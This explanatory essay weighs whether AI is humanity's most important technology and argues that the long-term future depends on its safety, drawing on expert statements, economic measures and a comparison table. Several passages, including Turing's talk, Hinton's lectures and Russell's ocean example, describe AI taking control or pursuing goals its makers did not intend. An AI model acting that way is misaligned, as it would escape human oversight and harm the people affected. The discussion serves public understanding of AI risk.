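# The claim that AI is humanity's most important technology, and the argument that the long-term future depends on its safety

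## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. Most of its progress since about 2012 has come from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. Most people now use "AI" to mean large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. These models write, program, answer questions and operate other software for a user.

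Scientists, company heads, economists and philosophers have made two claims about AI. The importance claim is that AI is, or may become, the most important technology humanity develops. The safety claim is that a good long-term future requires advanced AI to be safe. People often make both claims together, and critics often answer both with a single objection.

The safety claim is that if anyone builds advanced AI, the long-term future depends on that AI being safe. It leaves open whether anyone should build it. The claim also makes safety necessary but not sufficient, since people with perfectly safe AI could still squander their future through war or neglect.

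### AI in December 2026

AI systems now work at the limit of what human specialists can do, and in some areas beyond it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge discovered it working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several independent checking programs had accepted it. During testing, the newest Claude models also solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices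 from scratch, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, rated AI systems above the vast majority of the world's engineers in software. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks such progress with a "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a human expert needs for a task. A model should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at around 50 minutes for the best models of March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and found that models were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom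 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and some abilities still grow exponentially with much longer tasks added. Newsroom America also reported that models do less well at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI also does some of the work of AI research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was historically, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

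Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, adding back the uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of improvement on test tasks therefore looks solid, but the horizon measured for any one model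 is rough and is a poor guide to how long a job that model will finish unaided in an office.

### Why neither claim implies the other

The importance claim could be true even if the safety claim is false. Writing made law codes, bookkeeping and science possible without giving anyone reason to fear human extinction, and AI might turn out to be similar. An engineered pathogen is the opposite case. Someone might one day build a virus able to end humanity, and a good future would require that nobody release it, but hardly anyone would rank that virus with the wheel or electricity as an important technology.

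The danger of AI would not make it *the* most important technology, even if whatever ends history counts as the most consequential thing in it. By that measure, the virus, a large enough nuclear arsenal and a murderous AI would all share first place. How to measure importance is a separate question.

A person can consistently accept one claim and reject the other. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, gathered signatures from AI experts and public figures for its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk that deserves global priority. Someone could sign it and still think that agriculture mattered more than AI ever will. Someone who expects AI to remake medicine and industry, but thinks its dangers are ordinary ones that engineers will fix along the way, accepts only the claim about importance.

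The two claims share a good deal of their evidence, which is probably why people conflate them. The abilities that would make AI important are often the ones that would make it dangerous. Clark's example is programming, where better coding models turned out to be better at both defending computer networks and breaking into them. So a discovery about what AI can do will often make both claims more likely or both less likely, even though neither follows from the other.

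### The safety argument in four premises

The case for working on AI safety for the sake of the long-term future has four premises.

1. AI will probably become powerful enough to shape the course of history.
2. The long-term future could hold very great value.
3. Unsafe AI could destroy that value or permanently reduce it.
4. Work on safety can lower the danger at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that such work deserves a high priority. Premises 1 to 3 support the safety claim itself. Premise 4 turns that claim into advice, because there is no reason to spend money on a danger that nobody can reduce.

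Let *V* be the value of a good long-term future, *L* the share of it that a catastrophe would remove, and *Δp* the amount by which a programme of safety work lowers the probability of that catastrophe. The expected benefit of the programme is *Δp* × *L* × *V*. The argument requires this to be greater than *C*, the value of what is given up for the programme, including any benefits of AI that it delays. Suppose, for illustration, that the programme cuts the chance of losing everything from 5% to 4.9%. The expected benefit is then a thousandth of *V*, which is still enormous if *V* is enormous. Much of the dispute over the argument is about whether *V* should be counted in full and whether anyone can estimate *Δp*.

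Premise 1 is much weaker than the importance claim because it doesn't rank AI against other technologies. The importance claim ranks AI above all others, including those not yet invented. Gunpowder and the ocean-going ship both shaped the course of history, though few people would call either the most important technology. Showing that AI will never matter as much as writing would refute the importance claim but not the safety argument.

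Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published one of the fullest popular versions of this reasoning, *The "most important century" blog post series*, on his blog, Cold Takes. The series contains material for all four premises, but his confidence varies a lot between them. He thought it more likely than not that this century would bring AI able to automate scientific and technological advance, and he took it as uncontroversial that such a system would be momentous. He argued that technology could eventually produce a long-lasting civilisation spread across the galaxy, which might be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between. If the AI systems that got humanity there pursued objectives incompatible with human ones, things could go wrong very quickly. He was much less sure what to do about it. He found it hard to tell whether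 many possible actions would make matters better or worse, so he asked readers to be vigilant and to take steps that look good on almost any assumption. A reader could accept everything in the series up to that point and still doubt premise 4.

### The main terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. A single AGI could draft a contract, diagnose a rare disease and learn an unfamiliar profession from its textbooks. Some definitions are more demanding than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to end in catastrophe if it arrives this decade, uses a strict one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes the leading companies' goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, including in social situations. A forecast that AGI will arrive in a certain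 year means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

The game-playing program AlphaZero was strikingly general for its time, but it fell short of full generality because it could only play board games. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a page of extracts from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, recounts how the same algorithm mastered chess and also learned Go from scratch, far surpassing every human Go player within eight hours.

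*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A system that surpassed human experts in medicine, engineering, diplomacy and military strategy by as much as AlphaZero surpassed the Go champions would be a superintelligence. Solving a problem in one field is not enough, however hard the problem. For example, the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in the same month that METR's staff could find no use for the tests AI models had designed for them.

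*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. In an example of failure from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, retold in the magazine Works in Progress, people ask an AI to stop the oceans from turning acidic. It develops a catalyst that sets off a rapid chemical reaction, which restores the water but also consumes much of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The AI follows its instructions exactly, but its makers also wanted many things they hadn't thought to mention, such as breathable air.

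An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if nobody died when it took power. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines "AI existential safety" as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to extinction in their moral significance. Because that threshold is moral, two people who agree about every fact may disagree about whether a given outcome meets it.

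*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. A longtermist might fund work to prevent nuclear war partly for the sake of people who will be born thousands of years from now. Someone who cares only about the present generation could support the same work, because a nuclear war would kill people alive today, and could support work on AI safety for the same reason. Longtermism matters to the safety argument mainly because it affects how large *V* is and how much weight it should get.

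### Three senses of "safe"

People who call an AI system safe may mean that it does what its developers and users intend, that nobody misuses it, or that society remains able to correct mistakes. A system can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in the others.

Doing what is intended requires both alignment and reliability. Russell's ocean-cleaning machine does not do what is intended, and neither would a medical model that pursued the right goal but misread the scan. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in Works in Progress, contrasts this with the ancient problem of people misusing their tools: "technology misusing itself is a novel problem."

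People can still use technology to do harm, and a perfectly obedient AI can make this problem worse because it will carry out every request, including one for a weapon. CAIS argues that when many people have access to a powerful technology, one of them is enough to cause great harm. Its example is an AI assistant that gives non-experts the designs for a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. Safety in this sense depends as much on who has access to the system as on the system itself. Anthropic's two newest models, for example, are the same model under two names. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, and requires organisations working in those fields to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

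The ability to correct mistakes lies more with institutions than with machines. Even if every AI system did what its users intended and no criminal ever got hold of one, governments and firms might still hand over so many decisions, so fast, that by the time people noticed a bad result they had lost the skill or the power to reverse it. Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* starts from the similarly broad question of what decides whether advanced AI goes well or badly. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then executive director of AI-Austin.org, told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, that AI would bring profound change even before it became "advanced". She doubted that people would prepare well for it, because civic systems do little to encourage long-term planning.

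Progress on one count can make another worse. Making a model more obedient helps its rightful users, but it also helps anyone who steals it. A law that let only three vetted companies run the strongest models would make misuse by outsiders rarer, but it would give those companies power that the public might later struggle to take back.

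## What "most important technology" can mean

People may call a technology important because nearly everyone uses it, because it made them richer, because it reordered their societies, because they would be much worse off without it, or because it permanently changed the course of history. Agriculture ranks high on almost all of these measures, which makes it easy to overlook how different they are. Most other technologies rank high on some and low on others, so AI could be the most important technology by one measure and rank much lower by another.

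### Breadth of use

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave economists their standard test of breadth. A general-purpose technology is used across the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention in the industries that use it more rewarding, which in turn makes the technology more worth improving. The electric motor is a clear example. It supplied less than 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Electric motors made power cheaper and also let factory owners rearrange their machines. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine. Once each machine had its own motor, they could line the machines up in the order of the work.

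The range of a technology's uses is hard to predict. People first used computers for jobs they already thought of as calculation, such as keeping bank accounts, and hardly anyone expected computers to one day regulate the fuel in car engines.

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey expand the test to six features. One added feature is the lack of a close substitute, which rules out the felt-tipped pen because it has many uses but improved only slightly on earlier writing tools. Printing is a borderline case because it does a single job. It fails a definition that requires many uses but meets the broader one that Bekar and colleagues prefer, which requires only wide use.

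They deliberately leave economic growth out of the test. Lasers are used in shops, hospitals and observatories, but they fitted into the existing economy without the upheaval that electricity caused. The cotton gin, an example from the economic historian Alexander Field, had only one purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity.

AI comfortably passes the test for a general-purpose technology, and many economists class it as one, including Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) in *AI and the Economy*. This is weaker support for the importance claim than it sounds, because by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account every period has a handful of such technologies. The classification groups AI with the steam engine and the computer but doesn't rank it above them.

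### Growth and living standards

A second way to measure importance is by how much a technology adds to output, incomes and health. Statisticians measure these, but it is difficult to say which technology caused which gain. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that the greatest benefits of electrification appeared in the industries that used electricity, not in the electricity industry itself. For the same reason, the revenue of AI companies is a poor guide to AI's economic importance. Even decades of data may not settle the matter. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity, while the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the electricity and information technology eras were similar.

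Some economic comparisons rest on a model instead of data. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that AI resembles writing more than it resembles the steam engine. They describe the output of mental work, *P*, as

*P* = *A* × *C*^α × *K*^β × *E*^γ

where *C* is human mental capacity, *K* is the knowledge people can reach, *E* is the effort they put in and *A* is a constant. The exponents add up to one. Writing and printing increased *K*, whereas AI multiplies both *C* and *E*. If each exponent were a third, ten times as much accessible knowledge would raise output 2.2 times, and AI that multiplied capacity and effort by ten would raise it 4.6 times. The formula shows how AI could outdo printing, but the conclusion is already in the assumptions. Nothing in it establishes how large AI's multipliers are, and writing surely increased mental capacity too, as anyone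 who tries long division without paper will find.

### Size of social change

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, an AI system qualifies if it meets any of three conditions: it can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that causes such a transition; it can do the work that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at a similar cost to hiring people; or it is itself the main cause of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. A system could meet this definition without having a humanlike mind or abilities as broad as a human's.

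Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how large a change it described. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

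Other writers use "transformative" for smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three levels of "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would shift the measures of human progress themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for this last level.

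*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined transformative AI very differently, as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. In rich countries, machines have already taken over most of the farm labour that occupied the majority of people a few centuries ago, but this took generations. Replacing half of all work could be a revolution or a long adjustment, depending on how fast it happens and what people do next.

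### Difference made

Another measure compares the actual world with one that lacks the technology, and it has to allow for substitutes. Bekar and colleagues imagine removing electricity and letting everyone switch to the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace telephones, but computers and electron microscopes would have no substitute. They use the number of technologies that would disappear as a rough gauge of how general-purpose electricity has become. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

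Another possible measure of importance is how far an invention jumped ahead of the existing trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly contributed more progress than another century on the old trend would have. This method measures an invention's effect on only one technical quantity, and a record-breaking machine can change society very little.

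### Lasting effect on history

The size of a change doesn't determine how long it lasts. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of a small but lasting change is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still standard, although its layout is commonly regarded as poor. Lasting importance requires both size and permanence. A technology might have both by opening a path that people then keep to (as farming did), by fixing values or institutions in place, or by ending human history.

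Nuclear weapons show why this measure should be treated separately. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes them as a source of civilisation-scale risk, although ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties. They have done little to raise incomes, but a large enough nuclear war could undo much of what the other technologies achieved.

### The Technological Richter Scale

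In his book *On the Edge*, the statistician Nate Silver proposed a scale for technologies modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and events at higher levels are rarer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's definitions in full in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The lower levels run from a passing thought to inventions like the Post-it note and the video recorder at level 6. The top four levels are the relevant ones for AI.

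- Level 7 is for the leading inventions of a decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life. Credit cards are near the bottom of the level and social media near the top.
- Level 8 is for candidates for technology of the century, which disrupt the whole of society. Silver's examples are cars, electricity and the internet.
- Level 9 is for the most important inventions of all time, few enough to count on one or two hands. He lists fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press, and argues for including nuclear weapons.
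- Level 10 is for a technology that begins a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet. AI taking humanity's dominant position on Earth would qualify.

The scale has no unit. One earthquake can be called ten times as powerful as another because a seismograph records how much the ground moves, but Silver doesn't say what to measure when comparing electricity with social media. Rankings are therefore a matter of opinion. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7. Mowshowitz moved it down to a low 6 at best because it lost heavily to level 6 inventions in a poll he ran.

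Level 9 also mixes what technologies have done with what they might do. Fire is there for its actual effects, while Silver includes nuclear weapons because, in expected-value terms, they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. If potential counts, AI might already deserve a high score for dangers that have not come about, but otherwise nuclear weapons probably belong lower down. A score of 10 for AI would also not indicate whether the new epoch was good.

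The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, ran into these problems when it adopted the scale. Its version, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists the Industrial Revolution at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, neither of which is a single technology. The institute asked panelists for the probability of AI reaching each level by the end of 2040. It will not score their answers, because it considers the question "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful reasoning instead.

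Averaging levels on the scale can also greatly understate the impact a forecaster expects. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to end up at level 7 or level 9. The average level is 8. But if level 7 represents 1 unit of impact, level 8 represents 10 and level 9 represents 100. The average impact is then 50.5 units, about five times that of a level 8 technology.

### Seven technologies, five rankings

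The table ranks seven technologies from 1 (most important) to 7 under each measure. The first four columns cover effects up to December 2026, and the last also counts what a technology could end after that. Most rankings are rough judgements because nobody has data for comparing technologies as different as fire and electricity.

| Technology | Breadth of use | Growth and living standards | Size of social change | Difference made | Lasting effect, including what it could end |
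|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Agriculture | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Writing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Printing | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Electricity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| AI | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Electricity ranks first for breadth and for living standards, agriculture for social change, and fire for the difference it made, since metalworking, pottery and engines would not exist without it. Nuclear weapons rank last in two columns and first in another, where AI is second. Both would rank much lower in that column if it counted only what has already happened, and AI's second place depends on the dangers being real.

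Several of these rankings are open to dispute. Agriculture ranks second for growth because it fed far more people, but many archaeologists think early farmers ate worse than the foragers before them, and agriculture might rank near the bottom if judged by income per person over its first few thousand years. It is unclear even whether nuclear weapons made things better or worse, because historians disagree about whether deterrence prevented another world war.

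The rows also differ in breadth. "Agriculture" covers crops, livestock, irrigation and storage, while printing is much closer to being one invention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a radical transformation alone; clusters of technologies did, perhaps together with other social factors. They suggest that AI may be a kind of exception, because it is an underlying method that produces its own cluster, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. That is a fair reason to treat AI as one entry, but doing so gives it an advantage over technologies that are defined more narrowly.

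### Does electricity inherit AI's importance?

AI runs on electricity. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that the transistor could not have come before electricity, and AI could not have come before the transistor. If we measure a technology's importance by everything that would be lost without it, AI counts toward the importance of electricity.

Suppose that a world with neither technology is worth 100 units, a world with electricity alone is worth 150, and a world with both is worth 250. Removing AI loses 100 units. Removing electricity loses 150, because AI goes too. If technologies are ranked by these losses, AI cannot rank above electricity as long as electricity's other uses are worth having. By the same reasoning, fire outranks electricity, so the claim that AI is the most important technology is false whatever AI can do. The method also counts AI's 100 units twice, so the two losses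 add up to 250 units even though the two technologies together added only 150.

Crediting each technology with what it added when it arrived avoids the double counting. Electricity added 50 units to a world that had neither, and AI added 100 to a world that already had electricity, so AI ranks first. The Shapley value, a compromise from game theory, averages each technology's contribution over every possible order of arrival. AI would add nothing if it arrived before electricity, so its average is 50 units and electricity's is 100, which puts electricity first again even though the facts haven't changed.

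Which method to use depends on the purpose. A historian explaining how the modern world became possible can reasonably ask what would vanish without electricity. A government deciding what to do about AI has to take electricity as given, so it needs to know what AI adds to a world that already has it. People who call AI the most important technology are usually talking about future changes, so the fairest reading of their claim is that it concerns what AI adds when it arrives.

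### Who gets the credit for what AI invents?

If an AI system designs a cheap fusion reactor that remakes the economy, people may credit the change to the reactor. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, the AI would still count as transformative if it could do all the work of the scientists. There is a precedent for crediting a method over its products. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote, called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing" because it gave breeders a way to produce superior corn for one locality after another.

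But if credit passes back from the reactor to the AI, why shouldn't it pass from the AI to electricity? One answer is that the AI found the good design, while electricity would have powered a bad one just as readily. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that AI deserves all the credit, since human researchers might have found the same design later.

The delay offers a way to divide the credit. AI's contribution is the invention's yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years by which AI brings it forward, and the rest belongs to the invention and whoever would otherwise have made it. If a vaccine saves 400,000 lives a year and AI brings it forward by 15 years, AI's contribution is 6 million lives, however long the vaccine stays in use. If people would never have found the vaccine on their own, AI gets the credit for every life the vaccine saves.

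This matters for the importance claim because, as Our World in Data puts it, intelligence is the main driver of innovation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If everything happened ten times as fast, an invention due in ten years would arrive nine years early, and one due in a hundred years would arrive ninety years early. AI's total contribution would be the sum of all those head starts, which could easily exceed the contribution of any one invention, even if AI received no credit for the inventions themselves.

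### Important so far, by 2040, and ever

The historical record is the relevant evidence for how important AI has been so far. It covers who uses AI, what they produce with it, and how their incomes, health and institutions have changed compared with those of similar people who don't use it. Electricity is well ahead of AI on that evidence, as expected given that it has had more than a century to spread. The record provides little evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet.

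Claims about 2040 need forecasts, which can draw on trends in AI's abilities, how quickly firms adopt it, and experiments that test whether it speeds up research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts assigned the most probability to level 8, the level of electricity. Economists could at least try to answer a more precise question based on Karnofsky's threshold, which is whether AI can do work that accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016.

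History is also a weak starting point. Karnofsky counts two epochal transitions in about 10,000 years and concludes that nobody should dismiss a third as unprecedented. That rate alone implies only about a 0.3% chance of another in the 14 years to 2040. The rate has surely risen, since the world has far more researchers now than in 5000 BC, and one of the two transitions came within the last 300 years. Still, a confident forecast of a third by 2040 must rest mainly on evidence about AI.

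No statistic can show that AI is the most important technology *ever*, because that ranking includes technologies nobody has thought of. The answer depends on how far AI could go in principle and who gets the credit for its inventions. If AI does most of the inventing from now on and the inventor gets the credit, almost every later breakthrough adds to AI's importance, and it becomes very hard for another technology to surpass it. But something that AI designs in 2090 could rank above AI if each invention is credited separately.

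## What experts and institutions have said

Scientists, executives and economists have made versions of both claims since the early years of electronic computing. Some used their own words in a lecture or interview, and others signed short texts that an organiser had written. The wording differs enough that a reader could accept some of the statements and reject others.

### Turing, Asilomar and Pichai

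In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He asked listeners to assume for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines. Such machines, he said, would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded. He compared the outcome to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a nation that destroys its machines for fear that they will supplant people. Turing gave no date, proposed no precautions, and did not explain why or how cleverer machines would take control. In 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good added that such machines could design even better machines.

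The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and the participants agreed on 23 principles. According to the Importance Principle, advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it with matching care and resources. In *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, Conn (2017) introduced the principle with a list of earlier turning points, including fire, agriculture and the industrial revolution, and wrote that many people expected advanced AI to "tower over" them. The principle itself does not rank AI above them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom Conn interviewed, objected that the principle would be just as true of the steam engine or of fire. The principle can still be right, but someone can agree with it without accepting that AI is humanity's most important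 technology.

The wording also allowed for very different expectations. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, strongly agreed with the principle because he expected people working with AI to make progress on health, education and the environment. He thought autonomous AI was too far off to be a realistic prospect. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told Conn that human-level AI would be the most impactful event in human history and that nobody could over-prepare for it.

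Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed AI's importance in 2018 at a town hall hosted by the American channel MSNBC. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* quotes him as saying, "AI is probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on." He added that he thought of it as more profound than electricity or fire, a comparison he has since repeated. His remark is very close to the claim that AI is humanity's most important technology, though he said "probably" and was speaking as the head of a company that sells AI. He didn't explain what he meant by "profound". Electricity and fire rank highest on different measures of importance, so AI would have to surpass each of them on a different one.

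### The statements on extinction and superintelligence

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement presupposes some risk of extinction but doesn't say how large it is or when it might occur.

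CAIS kept the text short on purpose. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS wrote that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might make this easier. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told the New York Times that brevity would also unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

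On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a more demanding statement (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton and Bengio as signers, along with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signers.

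The signers gave different reasons for their support. Bengio described what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he was setting conditions for building it. Stuart Russell denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thought superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry argued that by definition nobody could understand or control it. If researchers agreed on a safe design and the public supported it, Bengio and Russell might be satisfied, but Fry's objection would still apply. Signatures from actors and royalty are evidence of how widely the concern has spread, but they barely help to establish whether engineers can control such a system.

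### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a text that the Daily Herald noted was four sentences long. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave at Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed. They included the left-leaning economist Paul Krugman, the right-leaning historian Niall Ferguson and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

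The statement opens with a forecast that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Possible effects include large-scale job losses and much higher living standards. The statement hedges these forecasts, but it says without qualification that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to study these changes and build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people.

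A transformation on that scale would easily meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. It would also mean that AI had a larger economic effect than the steam engine, though not necessarily larger than farming or fire.

"We Must Act Now" concerns the economy and contains nothing about extinction or loss of control, while the 2023 statement contains nothing about growth, wages or living standards. A person could sign the first while expecting AI to double incomes without endangering anyone, or the second while expecting AI to do little for the economy before it escapes control. The combined list of signatories is therefore not a list of people who endorse both claims, although some, including Bengio, signed both texts.

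The people who refused to sign mostly objected to the last sentence. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepted that AI might have big effects and bring risks, but thought policymakers had no idea how to steer it. He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. The economics writer Noah Smith complained in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that the text recommended no policy. He said that if the organisers later published a list of policies, readers would associate him with it even if he had signed only the first text. He also argued that inventors can't know in advance whether a technology will complement workers or replace them, since James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power.

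Andrew McAfee, who has studied the digital economy with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, published a rewritten version of the open letter instead of signing it. In geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he called the letter's verbs too timid and changed "may become" to "is likely to become". He rejected the call to steer AI and doubted that an unprecedented transformation would come by 2030. His version expressed more confidence in AI's growing power than the original did, so a missing signature doesn't show that a person thinks AI is unimportant.

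### Three speakers in the autumn of 2026

Jack Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17, 2026. He told them that the singularity had begun, meaning a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence was that AI systems had that year supplied core insights for solving old mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment remotely, all using the same underlying technology.

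Clark made a firmer prediction than the economists, who had used the word "may". He said that progress across science will speed up in the coming years and will bring "great wealth and potentially great peril". He devoted the lecture to the benefits and asked his audience to prepare so that countries could share in them. He acknowledged that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it.

Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures in Toronto on November 9–11, 2026, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Hinton admitted he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that neural networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the problem to a five-year-old supervising an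 adult, though the gap in intelligence could be much larger. The comparison explains why supervision would be hard, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would have its own goals. Hinton treats that as a separate point, since being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things".

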